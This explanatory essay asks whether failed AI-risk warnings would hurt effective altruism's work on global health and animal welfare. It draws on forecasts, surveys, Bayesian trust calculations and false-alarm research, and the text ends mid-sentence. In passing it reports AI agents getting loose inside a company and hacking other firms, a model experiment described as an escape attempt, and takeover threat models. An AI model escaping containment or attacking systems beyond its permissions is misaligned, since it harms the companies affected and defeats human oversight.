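# Would failed AI risk warnings damage effective altruism's other causes?

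## What is the worry, and which movement does it concern?

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who try to find out how to help others the most, and then do it. It took shape around 2011, mostly in Britain and the United States. Its members give money, choose careers and do research, and they argue a lot about which broad problems, or "causes", to work on. Global health and poverty is the oldest of the main causes, and malaria nets are the usual example. Another is animal welfare, mainly for farm animals. A third group of causes concerns catastrophes that could kill much or all of humanity, such as pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence.

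Effective altruists have warned publicly for more than a decade that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, possibly as severe as human extinction. Some members and some critics fear that if people come to regard those warnings as false, the movement will lose credibility on everything else it supports, including malaria nets.

A handful of organisations do much of the movement's work. GiveWell looks for charities in poor countries that save or improve the most lives per dollar; in one recent year it raised $415 million and directed $397 million. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, began as a project inside GiveWell and later became independent. It advises very rich donors, above all Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014,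 saved an estimated 100,000 lives through global health grants and improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. It also funds work on AI risk. 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of hours in a working life, gives free career advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's conferences and supports it without directing it. Nobody leads EA or speaks for it as a whole, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP.

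### How AI moved towards the centre

In the summer of 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to an effective altruism (EA) conference on Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He had thought of EA as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", he recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), but most of his conversations there were about AI. In his Vox article about the conference, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he praised GiveWell for pushing philanthropy towards evidence and effective altruists for taking factory farming seriously. But he complained that a movement which had started with global poverty was turning into a funder of computer science research. Several people at the conference had told him that poverty was, by comparison, a "rounding error".

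The phrase came from an argument about expected value, which is how much good an outcome would do multiplied by the probability that an action brings it about. The argument is that so many people may one day live if humanity survives that even a minuscule cut in the chance of extinction has a higher expected value than preventing the genocide of a billion people. Matthews attributed this reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, but objected that nobody can tell whether giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lowers the chance of disaster by one tiny amount or by another many times smaller. In a passage that Scott Alexander quoted in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Matthews called such probabilities "literally just made up".

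Matthews now says his main fear at the time was that an interesting puzzle about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do enormous good for the poorest people and the most vulnerable animals. This fear of diversion is related to the reputational worry but different from it. Diversion hurts the other causes by taking their money and talent, while a loss of credibility could hurt them even if they kept all their funding.

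Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague replied to him on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They rejected the "rounding error" talk outright, pointed to GiveWell and three other groups that still worked mainly on poverty, and wrote that the members preparing for AI were "in the minority". They said the movement would always have room for people working on a wide range of causes. Because these causes share one name, trouble with one can affect the others.

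The share of the movement that prioritizes AI risk has grown. In the first survey of its members, in 2015, global health and poverty clearly led. In the 2024 round, with about 1,850 respondents, Julie Pedersen and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* found AI risk level with global health. Roughly 70 percent of respondents rated each a top or near-top priority; 35 percent put AI risk in the highest category and 30 percent put global health there. Animal welfare had climbed as well. Highly engaged members, who are presumably the most likely to speak for the movement, lean more towards catastrophic risks than less engaged members do. Asked how they would divide the movement's resources, respondents who called themselves highly engaged gave 38.9 percent to causes aimed at the long-term future, including global catastrophic risks, and 29.6 percent to helping people alive now. Less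 engaged respondents gave 29.7 percent and 45.8 percent.

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the report that eNCA carried that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but that global health and development has for many years received "much more money than AI". If he is right, the movement has tied its reputation to AI safety while giving more to global health and development, so one might worry that failed AI warnings would hurt the latter too.

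It is also not settled whether effective altruism (EA) and AI safety will stay together. In October 2025, William MacAskill (2025), one of EA's founders, described the movement as at a crossroads in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. He reported that some people expected EA to fade away now that AI safety had become a movement of its own, while others wanted it to return to classic causes such as global health and animal welfare. MacAskill wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people are paid for. That would include neglected questions such as the welfare and character of AI systems. His proposal would associate EA's name even more closely with AI, whereas a return to the classic causes would weaken that association.

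### The 80,000 Hours decision

On 20 March 2025, Niel Bowerman, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, announced that the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI (Bowerman 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*). Its ranking of problems did not change, since it had placed AI risk first since 2016. But it would now do "little to no investigation" of careers in causes unrelated to AI and set a higher bar for listing such jobs on its job board. It would write hardly anything new about these causes, though existing articles would stay online.

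80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards AGI partly because it thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI by 2030, and saw a short period in which people could still shape laws and norms. It also lacked enough writers and researchers to cover both AI and other subjects well. It described itself as "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Through January 2026, the website version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* referred to AGI by 2030. It now refers to the next decade because, as the organisation explains in a note, it considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. The organisation gives neither period a probability above one half.

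Some readers of the announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had reservations. One was excited about the new direction but sad to lose the old adviser, and wrote that newer projects could not quickly replace its thirteen years of refinement and community trust. Another, Håkon Harnes, asked whether a separate brand for the AI work might preserve the organisation's name as a neutral adviser, and whether newcomers, who often arrive through global health or animal welfare, would still find a way in. He also asked what would happen if AI reached a plateau at abilities that were impressive but clearly not transformative. In that case, he wrote, going all in on AI "could affect 80,000 Hours' credibility for years to come". The organisation acknowledged that its reputation might suffer but kept to its plan.

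Another commenter suspected that this argument had been quietly holding back EA's work on AI for some time, and asked whether the movement would gain a reputation for spotting the biggest cause of all before anyone else if it turned out to be right. Matthews is at least one example. He now works for Coefficient Giving, and he considers it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015. The people he had met at the conference included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the personality of its model Claude. Matthews writes that he trusts the people who foresaw transformative AI far more than he used to, and tries not to dismiss their stranger predictions. He is only one convert, and his employer funds the field, so his case is weak evidence about the public. He was also won over by the importance of AI, which is different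 from a catastrophe. But any estimate of the trust EA may lose through its warnings has to subtract the trust it may gain.

### Four claims in a chain

Harnes asked about a single organisation. The wider worry concerns the whole movement, and it needs four claims to hold together:

1. People come to see the AI warnings as false.
2. They then put less trust in those who gave the warnings.
3. They attach that loss of trust to effective altruism, rather than to a particular company, author or forecaster.
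4. The distrust spreads to causes that have nothing to do with AI, so that work on malaria or on caged hens loses money, allies or recruits.

Any one of these can fail. AI may keep advancing, so that few people have reason to call the warnings false. People may forgive a warner whose alarm proved needless, as a patient forgives a doctor who ordered a scan that found nothing. They may blame somebody else, since many people who warn about AI have no connection with EA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and reputedly a key figure in the movement's early days, now distances himself from it, as eNCA reported. And a donor who decides that effective altruists were foolish about AI may still give to GiveWell, since the case for malaria nets does not depend on forecasts about AI.

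Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability that all four are true is the product *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄, where each term after the first is the probability of that claim given the earlier ones. For illustration, if each term were 0.7, the product would be about 0.24, and if each were 0.9, it would be about 0.66. Moderate disagreement about each claim can therefore produce a large disagreement about the worry. The claims also come in degrees, so all four could be true and the damage still slight if each audience lost only a little trust at each step.

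A wrong bet on AI would also waste money and careers, but that harm is separate from a loss of trust because it would happen even if no outsider noticed the mistake.

There is already some evidence for one of the claims, that people attach the warnings to effective altruism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has placed organisations with ties to EA in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher AI regulation. The Daily Caller, a conservative news site, called the movement "The AI Doomsday Cartel", and a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". eNCA reported all three in November 2026, after a run of public warnings about AI. Shrimp are an animal welfare concern, so the memo brought an unrelated cause into a dispute over AI. However, none of these attacks followed a failed warning. They came from critics who dislike the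 warnings while the question is still open, so they don't show how a more neutral audience would behave after a plateau.

### Whose trust is at stake

"Credibility" is too broad a term here, because the other causes depend on different people for different things. At least five audiences matter: the general public, donors, policymakers, journalists, and potential recruits to the movement.

The general public has had little to do with effective altruism, and its opinion affects the other causes mainly through small donations, shopping and votes. Many people may now first hear of effective altruists in connection with AI. An 80,000 Hours video about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" has had more than three million views, according to the organization's *Half-year update*.

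Donors could do harm much faster, because there are few large ones. Coefficient Giving alone has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends, compared with the $415 million that GiveWell raised from all donors in that earlier year. Such a funder has its own researchers and can judge a health charity without relying on anyone's AI predictions. Newer donors may know less. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from people other than its founding couple in 2024, and more than twice that amount in 2025 by November. It lets these donors support a fund for one cause without funding the others.

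Another source of money is closer to AI. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. If AI stalled, the value of that equity would probably fall, whatever people then thought of effective altruists. Outsiders could mistakenly blame a charity's resulting loss of funding on a loss of trust.

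Policymakers set foreign aid budgets and the rules for farms, so a single hostile official can undo more than many small donors could replace. They may also believe or mock a warning for political reasons that have little to do with whether it came true.

Most of these people learn about EA from journalists, who do not always keep its parts distinct. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, its staff met with journalists who thought it was part of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A reporter who can make that mistake may not carefully distinguish an AI forecast from a campaign for hens. EA's size also draws scrutiny. Matthews observed in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022) that a few philosophers giving away modest incomes hardly seemed worth attacking, whereas a multi-billion-dollar complex with political ambitions in America did.

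Harnes was thinking most directly of possible recruits. 80,000 Hours (2026) aims at able, altruistic students and professionals, typically between 18 and 45, and says that the younger ones are more willing to change careers and do unusual things. Possible recruits have little experience of the movement to offset a bad first impression. If they resemble the survey's less engaged respondents, many also care more about poverty than about the long-term future. A student like this who had heard of EA only as the people who were wrong about AI might never learn about GiveWell, and it would take years for any health charity to notice that it had lost an applicant.

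## What would count as the AI warnings having failed?

Four outcomes could lead a student to think that effective altruists were wrong about AI. In a *late arrival*, powerful AI does not come by the date forecasters gave. In a *harmless arrival*, it comes but no catastrophe follows. In *prevention*, people heed the warning and avert the catastrophe, so the warning looks false afterwards. In *good luck*, someone warns of a catastrophe with a low probability, say 10 percent, and it does not happen.

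Observers may call any of these outcomes a failure, but they reflect very differently on the warner. If advanced AI arrives later than predicted, the forecast is discredited, but the danger may still lie ahead. If people prevented the disaster, the warner was right. A perfectly informed warner who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent should see good luck nine times in ten. If AI arrives and proves harmless, that counts against a warner who was nearly sure of disaster, but for one who said 10 percent it is just another case of good luck.

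### Late arrival has become less likely

Håkon Harnes asked what a plateau in AI would do to the credibility of 80,000 Hours. He was worried that AGI would arrive late, which was a reasonable concern in 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for AGI from 2030 to 2033 that year, as a disillusioned member of the movement pointed out in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a late-2025 EA Forum post.

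In 2026, however, the best-known forecasts moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks milestones such as the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had again moved slightly earlier.

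Then in November METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 had been below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

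There were many other signs of progress. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A plateau at impressive but clearly not transformative abilities is now much less likely than it seemed when Harnes wrote.

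It is still quite possible that advanced AI will arrive slightly later than forecast, because the forecast dates are now so close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent. He also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence (AI that can do roughly everything better than people) in 2027 as the baseline. If the superhuman researcher came in 2029, the AI Futures Project would have missed its date, but that would hardly support the view that AI would stall.

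Dates are a particular problem for the group because the scenario that made it famous, *AI 2027* (2025), has a year in its title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians, the years by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. If AGI has not arrived by January 2028, people who know only the title will probably conclude that the forecast failed.

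Mowshowitz also separates several timelines that people tend to confuse: the time until AI has a given ability, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. A forecaster can be right about when AI gains an ability and wrong about every later stage. Now that AI is gaining these abilities, most of the uncertainty about how the warnings will be judged concerns the later stages.

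### Arrival without catastrophe

At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose described a "crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He thought people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. But the gravest warnings were about systems more capable than any yet released, so these releases are weak evidence that those warnings failed.

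Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction" (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). They give no firm date, though they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. This makes it hard to show that the warning has failed just because superintelligence is slow to arrive. But if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and it behaved well for years, that would count heavily against the warning, because MIRI is too confident in its prediction to easily attribute such an outcome to luck.

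AI was not entirely harmless in 2026 either. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the year since the book of that name, that AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Christiano thinks events like these are roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad. A calmer observer could reply that the companies noticed, paused some of their tests and carried on. Both readings fit the facts so far, so the incidents have not settled the argument.

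### Prevention, and the example of Y2K

The *preparedness paradox* is that a warning that leads to successful prevention looks false afterwards. The usual example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers feared they would fail when 99 became 00. They worked on repairs for over a decade before the public took notice. Governments spent billions, a United Nations centre tracked countries' readiness, and the United States and Russia cooperated so that a glitch in either side's early warning systems would not set off a nuclear launch. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people decided that it had all been a panic, and those who doubt the AI warnings still bring it up.

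Y2K was an easy case in one respect. Programmers knew how to fix the fault, and anyone who doubts it was real can set the clock forward on an unrepaired program and see what happens. The risks from AI have no agreed fix, and nobody will be able to test how 2027 would have gone without whatever precautions people take that year.

Prevention could still easily make it hard to tell whether the AI warnings had failed. Lifland and his co-authors assume in their forecast that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they urge the industry to pause. Christiano attaches a similar condition. If companies did pause, the forecasts would be neither right nor wrong, but anyone who had forgotten the condition would see only that the date had passed uneventfully.

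However, "we prevented it" is also the best excuse for a warner who was simply mistaken. The late-2025 post predicted that after a crash, some effective altruists would say that AI had been on course all along and that safety measures had held it back. To deserve credit for prevention, a warner needs independent evidence that somebody took a particular measure and that it stopped something dangerous, such as a fault that testers had already seen in an unprotected system. The warner's case is also stronger if they promised beforehand to reconsider by a set date.

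### What a quiet deadline should cost

How much trust should a warner lose when the event does not happen? Suppose an observer begins with even odds between two views. Either the warner is well informed, so that the chance of the event is whatever the warner says it is, *q*; or the event is practically impossible, with a chance of 0.1 percent. The deadline passes and nothing happens. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the observer's new trust in the warner:

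trust = (1 − *q*) ÷ [(1 − *q*) + 0.999]

The numerator is the probability that the event does not happen if the warner is well informed, and 0.999 is that probability if the event is practically impossible. A 10 percent warning gives 0.9 ÷ 1.899, or about 47 percent, and a 90 percent warning gives 0.1 ÷ 1.099, or about 9 percent. For ten independent 10 percent warnings, the probability that none of the events happens is 0.9¹⁰ (about 0.349) if the warner is well informed and 0.999¹⁰ (about 0.990) if the events are practically impossible.

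| What the warner said | Trust before | Trust after nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, once | 50% | 47% |
| 20 percent, once | 50% | 44% |
| 50 percent, once | 50% | 33% |
| 90 percent, once | 50% | 9% |
| 10 percent, ten independent times | 50% | 26% |

A single false alarm that gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe should hardly matter. It would take about 22 of them to do as much damage as one false alarm at 90 percent. But the damage adds up, even for a warner who gets the odds right every time. Someone who correctly announces a 10 percent risk every year for ten years has a 35 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and in that case will have lost about half of the observer's trust.

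This calculation assumes that the warnings are independent. Ten people who each put the chance of an AI takeover next year at 10 percent are forecasting the same event, so a year without a takeover counts against them only once. The calculation also leaves out everything else the observer learns. Suppose that AI agents break out of a test environment during the year, and that the observer thinks this is twice as likely if the warner is well informed as if the danger is imaginary. The observer's trust in the warner would then end the year at about 64 percent, higher than it began, even though no catastrophe occurred.

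If an extinction warning came true, nobody would be left to credit the person who gave it. People can therefore only judge that the warning hasn't come true yet or that it was wrong. Its record can improve only through less severe events along the way.

### Hearing only "doom"

The observer in this calculation remembers what probability the warner gave. Many people never hear the number, and if what reaches them is "AI will kill us all", they have in effect heard a warning of 90 percent or more. They will then apply the 9 percent figure to someone who said 10 percent. Experiments would be needed to show how far people reason this way, but it is easy to find cases where the number is dropped.

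On 10 November 2026, Christiano told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported this in Newsweek without giving a probability. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, gave more detail. Christiano had said that if developers built as fast as they could, a takeover within three years would be something like a coin flip, but that companies such as OpenAI would not do so. Dellinger also quoted another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, who put the chance of a disaster within a year at "maybe 20%".

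Four days later, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the website Futurism, opened by presenting the coin flip as a forecast for "the next year or so". The article also attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano and used them in its headline. As early as November 2027, anyone who relied on it could hold Christiano to a sentence he never spoke.

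Mishearing is only part of the problem, because some warners are close to certain. One EA Forum commenter, who put the chance of doom at about 90 percent, expected to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived and was willing to accept the damage to their reputation. Protesters from StopAI have carried posters that read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, thinks the protesters at least make themselves clear. He finds safety researchers so strangely calm and heavily qualified, for people who expect a possible apocalypse, that the public doubts they mean what they say. If he is right, a careful estimate of 10 percent, which protects a warner if the catastrophe doesn't happen, also makes people less likely to listen to the warning.

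### The record up to January 2025

In January 2025 an EA Forum contributor who was sympathetic to the warnings looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. The contributor started with five published accusations of crying wolf, including a Forbes opinion piece and a remark by Roose on his podcast, but none of them cited such a prediction. The contributor also found none in three documents that critics often have in mind: the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading scientists signed the same year, and a TIME article by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Finally, the contributor asked for examples on Twitter.

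Nothing that came back met the standard, but three replies had some substance.

- The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had proposed strict rules in 2023 for a class of models that it thought could threaten human existence if they were badly misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their makers did not intend. The class began at 10²³ arithmetic operations of training, a level that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. The author called this a mistake that made the crying-wolf charge more plausible, but insisted that proposing a rule differs from predicting a disaster.
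- StopAI had supposedly declared that every model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, demanded that companies delete them, and later taken the claim off its website. The author could not confirm this, found it believable, and counted it as the clearest case of crying wolf.
- OpenAI had held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Its worry was misinformation and similar misuse, however, and nobody had been predicting the end of the world.

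The search was rather weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and most of the author's followers were already on the author's side of the debate. The author acknowledged both problems, and also that nobody can prove such predictions do not exist without going through everything that anyone in the field has published. The result does not clear the field of failed warnings in the public's eyes either, because the standard was strict and the public does not use it. In the comments, a researcher complained that a popular Twitter account had made an experiment by the researcher's team sound as though a model had tried to escape in the real world. Another commenter thought the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word. Whoever was right, posts like that shape the general impression of alarm without making a prediction that anyone could check.

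The author conceded that if AI capable of disempowering humanity does not emerge within ten years at the most, by January 2035, "it will be fair to say that we have" cried wolf. This concession does not cover the case in which such an AI emerges but does not disempower humanity.

### Warnings that now carry dates

Since then people have made far more forecasts on the record. The oldest of the well-known ones comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its dangers. That year he predicted, with low confidence, that AI would be smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, and he repeated the same range in 2024 and 2025. That would move the window from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045, though even the sceptical writer of the late-2025 post thought this might be reading him too literally. His estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary more.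 Bensinger and colleagues quote him as giving a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at "more than 50%".

The wave of 2026 began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. His best-known sentence was that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Because this describes what his colleagues think could happen, it will still be true if everyone is alive in 2031, but few people are likely to remember it that way. He also told the Wall Street Journal that many of the most extreme scenarios might already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to 尹's (2026) Chinese account of the interview,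 *Anthropic研究员因担心AGI失控而辞职*.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both men, and *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post in full. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

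The November warnings have much shorter deadlines. Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, included in his 20 percent death, enslavement, and disruption of ordinary life by collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons, provided that misaligned AI is behind it.

| Who, and when | The warning | Probability | When one can judge it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
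| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years | Low confidence | 2028 to 2043 | *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade | None | End of 2030 | Marcus |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% | September 2036 | Marcus |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Humanity "might" no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months | None | By November 2027, if the loss is visible | Dellinger |
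| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Death, enslavement or severe disruption within a year | "Maybe 20%" | November 2027 | Dellinger |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 | Constantin |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher during 2027, without a slowdown | "Likely" | End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, without a slowdown | 35–65% | End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

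Several deadlines fall at the end of 2027. If that year passes without a catastrophe, an observer who began with even odds that Shlegeris is reliable should still put them at 44 percent. Christiano's warning covers nearly the same event in the same months, so the lack of a catastrophe should count only once against the two of them. The AI Futures Project is predicting abilities instead, and if those arrived late, its forecast would simply have been too early, unless companies had slowed down. If the abilities arrived on time and no disaster followed, people could fairly credit the project's forecasting while remaining unsure about the danger.

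Lifland's personal warning may be impossible to settle on time, because humans could in principle pass the point where their decisions matter some time before anyone notices. A calm November 2027 would therefore not quite prove him wrong. Some warnings have no date. The researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that he believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. Critics can reasonably complain that a warning without a date might be put off for ever.

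### Critics who have already reached a verdict

Several critics have called the warnings a failure without waiting for 2027. The bluntest is Ioan Marc Jones, writing for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026) he lists unimaginable risks that were supposedly imminent "five years ago, three years ago, last month, yesterday", adds job losses and loss of control, and concludes that none of it has come to pass. His link for the imminent risks leads to a newspaper report on the 2023 extinction statement, which asked governments to treat the risk of extinction as a global priority but gave no date. Jones also fears that exaggerated claims will make people dismiss dangers he takes seriously, including rogue AI that builds bioweapons. His worry about reputation is much like the one about malaria nets, except that the harm falls on other warnings about AI.

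Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares the AI forecasts with the computer models behind *The Limits to Growth* and with *The Population Bomb*, in which Paul Ehrlich predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. Ehrlich's prediction clearly failed, because the decade ended without that happening. But none of the AI catastrophe warnings in the table has reached its deadline. Recht also argues that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts", drawn from what engineers and investors say they intend to build. On that view, the forecasters would deserve little credit even if the predicted abilities arrived on schedule.

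Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, accepts that people inside the companies believe what they say, and he expects superintelligence eventually. But he rejects predictions of extinction by 2030, because he has never seen a careful explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill every human to doing it. He thinks a decade of talk of extinction has mostly brought the companies more money. Philip Ball, a science writer, says in Prospect magazine that the real dispute is about how the industry frames the subject rather than any probability.

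Whether or not Marcus and Ball are right, they are objecting to the reasons for the warnings, so readers can agree with them without any forecast failing. A critic could persuade people in 2026 that the warnings are false, and those who issued the warnings would miss this if they watched only the deadlines.

### Would a market crash count?

The late-2025 post was a message for the day the AI bubble burst. Its writer thought a bubble was highly probable and said a crash would be "a strong signal" that effective altruists had been too optimistic about AI's abilities. A crash might also hurt the movement's reputation by discrediting forecasts of imminent AGI, though the writer thought it was "too early to tell".

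Much of the supporting evidence concerned what AI could not do. The writer claimed that generative AI could do little that was practically useful or financially valuable for business customers. The philosopher Toby Ord had calculated that one popular training method would need a million times more total computing power to deliver another leap like those between earlier generations of GPT models. In a survey, 76 percent of AI experts had thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. This picture of AI is now out of date. By April 2026, a single programming product, Anthropic's Claude Code, was earning revenue at an annual rate of over $2.5 billion, and by November, progress had been faster than in the forecasts that the post had mocked as too fast.

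Even in 2025, some readers thought the post had claimed too much. One agreed that effective altruists were overestimating how near AGI was and would "incur some credibility costs", but said that a 10 percent chance of AGI within the decade would be enough to justify their work. Another objected that the money might do harm if it drew resources away from causes such as nuclear disarmament.

The argument from share prices has a separate flaw, which would remain even if AI had stalled. A share price reflects expected profits, and profits can disappoint because rivals offer similar models more cheaply, data centres cost too much, or interest rates rise. None of these makes an AI system less capable or less dangerous. One participant in the discussion, who shared the post's scepticism, read analysts' reports and found that the market was counting only on better spreadsheets, shopping and customer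 service, not on AGI. If so, a crash would mean that those modest hopes had been too high. It would hardly test a forecast of AGI, let alone a warning of catastrophe, though people who had just lost money on AI shares may still see it as evidence against both.

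## Do false alarms make people stop heeding a warner?

In June 2023 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested that the people warning about AI might have succeeded too soon. Leading scientists and company heads had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and political leaders were promising to take the subject seriously. But Ó hÉigeartaigh thought AI able to threaten humanity's existence was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, people would spend the next few years enjoying AI's benefits and living with its ordinary harms, and by 2028 the "2023 furore" would start to look "a bit silly". Politicians who had spoken up would regret it, and leaders who remembered the earlier alarm would be harder to persuade just as the most dangerous period was starting.

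He worried about whether people would listen to the next warning about AI, not about malaria nets. His worry concerns the second claim in the chain, that people trust a warner less when they think the warner's past warnings were false.

Several commenters doubted that 2028 would look like that. Even if transformative AI were still decades off, one wrote, AI would be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more to come, so few would think that the warners of 2023 had cried wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this "plausible-to-likely". Another reader expected a steady supply of disturbing incidents to keep people discussing the subject, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide. But someone else thought that if AI became useful to nearly everybody and did no large-scale harm, people would decide that the "doomers" had delayed something wonderful.

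By late 2026 the optimistic commenters look right about both the progress and the incidents, and hardly anyone now treats the 2023 statement as a fad. But the reply about useful and apparently harmless AI still holds, because it depends on what people conclude after powerful AI has arrived. Ó hÉigeartaigh's date may also prove apt for a reason he did not have in mind. Several of the new warnings have deadlines at the end of 2027, so the sequence he described, in which a loud alarm is followed by a quiet deadline and embarrassed leaders, could happen between 2026 and 2028, when AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2023.

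The best evidence on false alarms comes from recurring hazards, especially bad weather. Nobody has yet observed how a society responds to a failed extinction warning from AI researchers.

### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in the laboratory and collected the experiments in *Cry Wolf* (1984). His participants received a series of warnings, A, B and C, that an electric shock was coming. In one design, they had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as warning A began, so anyone who heeded a false alarm had usually acted before the experimenter could cancel it. Breznitz studied both fear and protective behaviour, and considered the false alarm effects he found relatively strong and reliable. However, his participants had almost no information except the warnings, whereas people outside a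 laboratory can look at the sky or ask a neighbour.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a more realistic task. More than 350 students at the University of Washington each looked after a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in virtual money. Leaving them unsalted cost nothing unless the temperature fell below freezing, which brought a $5,000 penalty. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent, since $1,000 is a fifth of $5,000. A computer aid recommended whether to salt, and the experimenters gave different groups aids with different thresholds:

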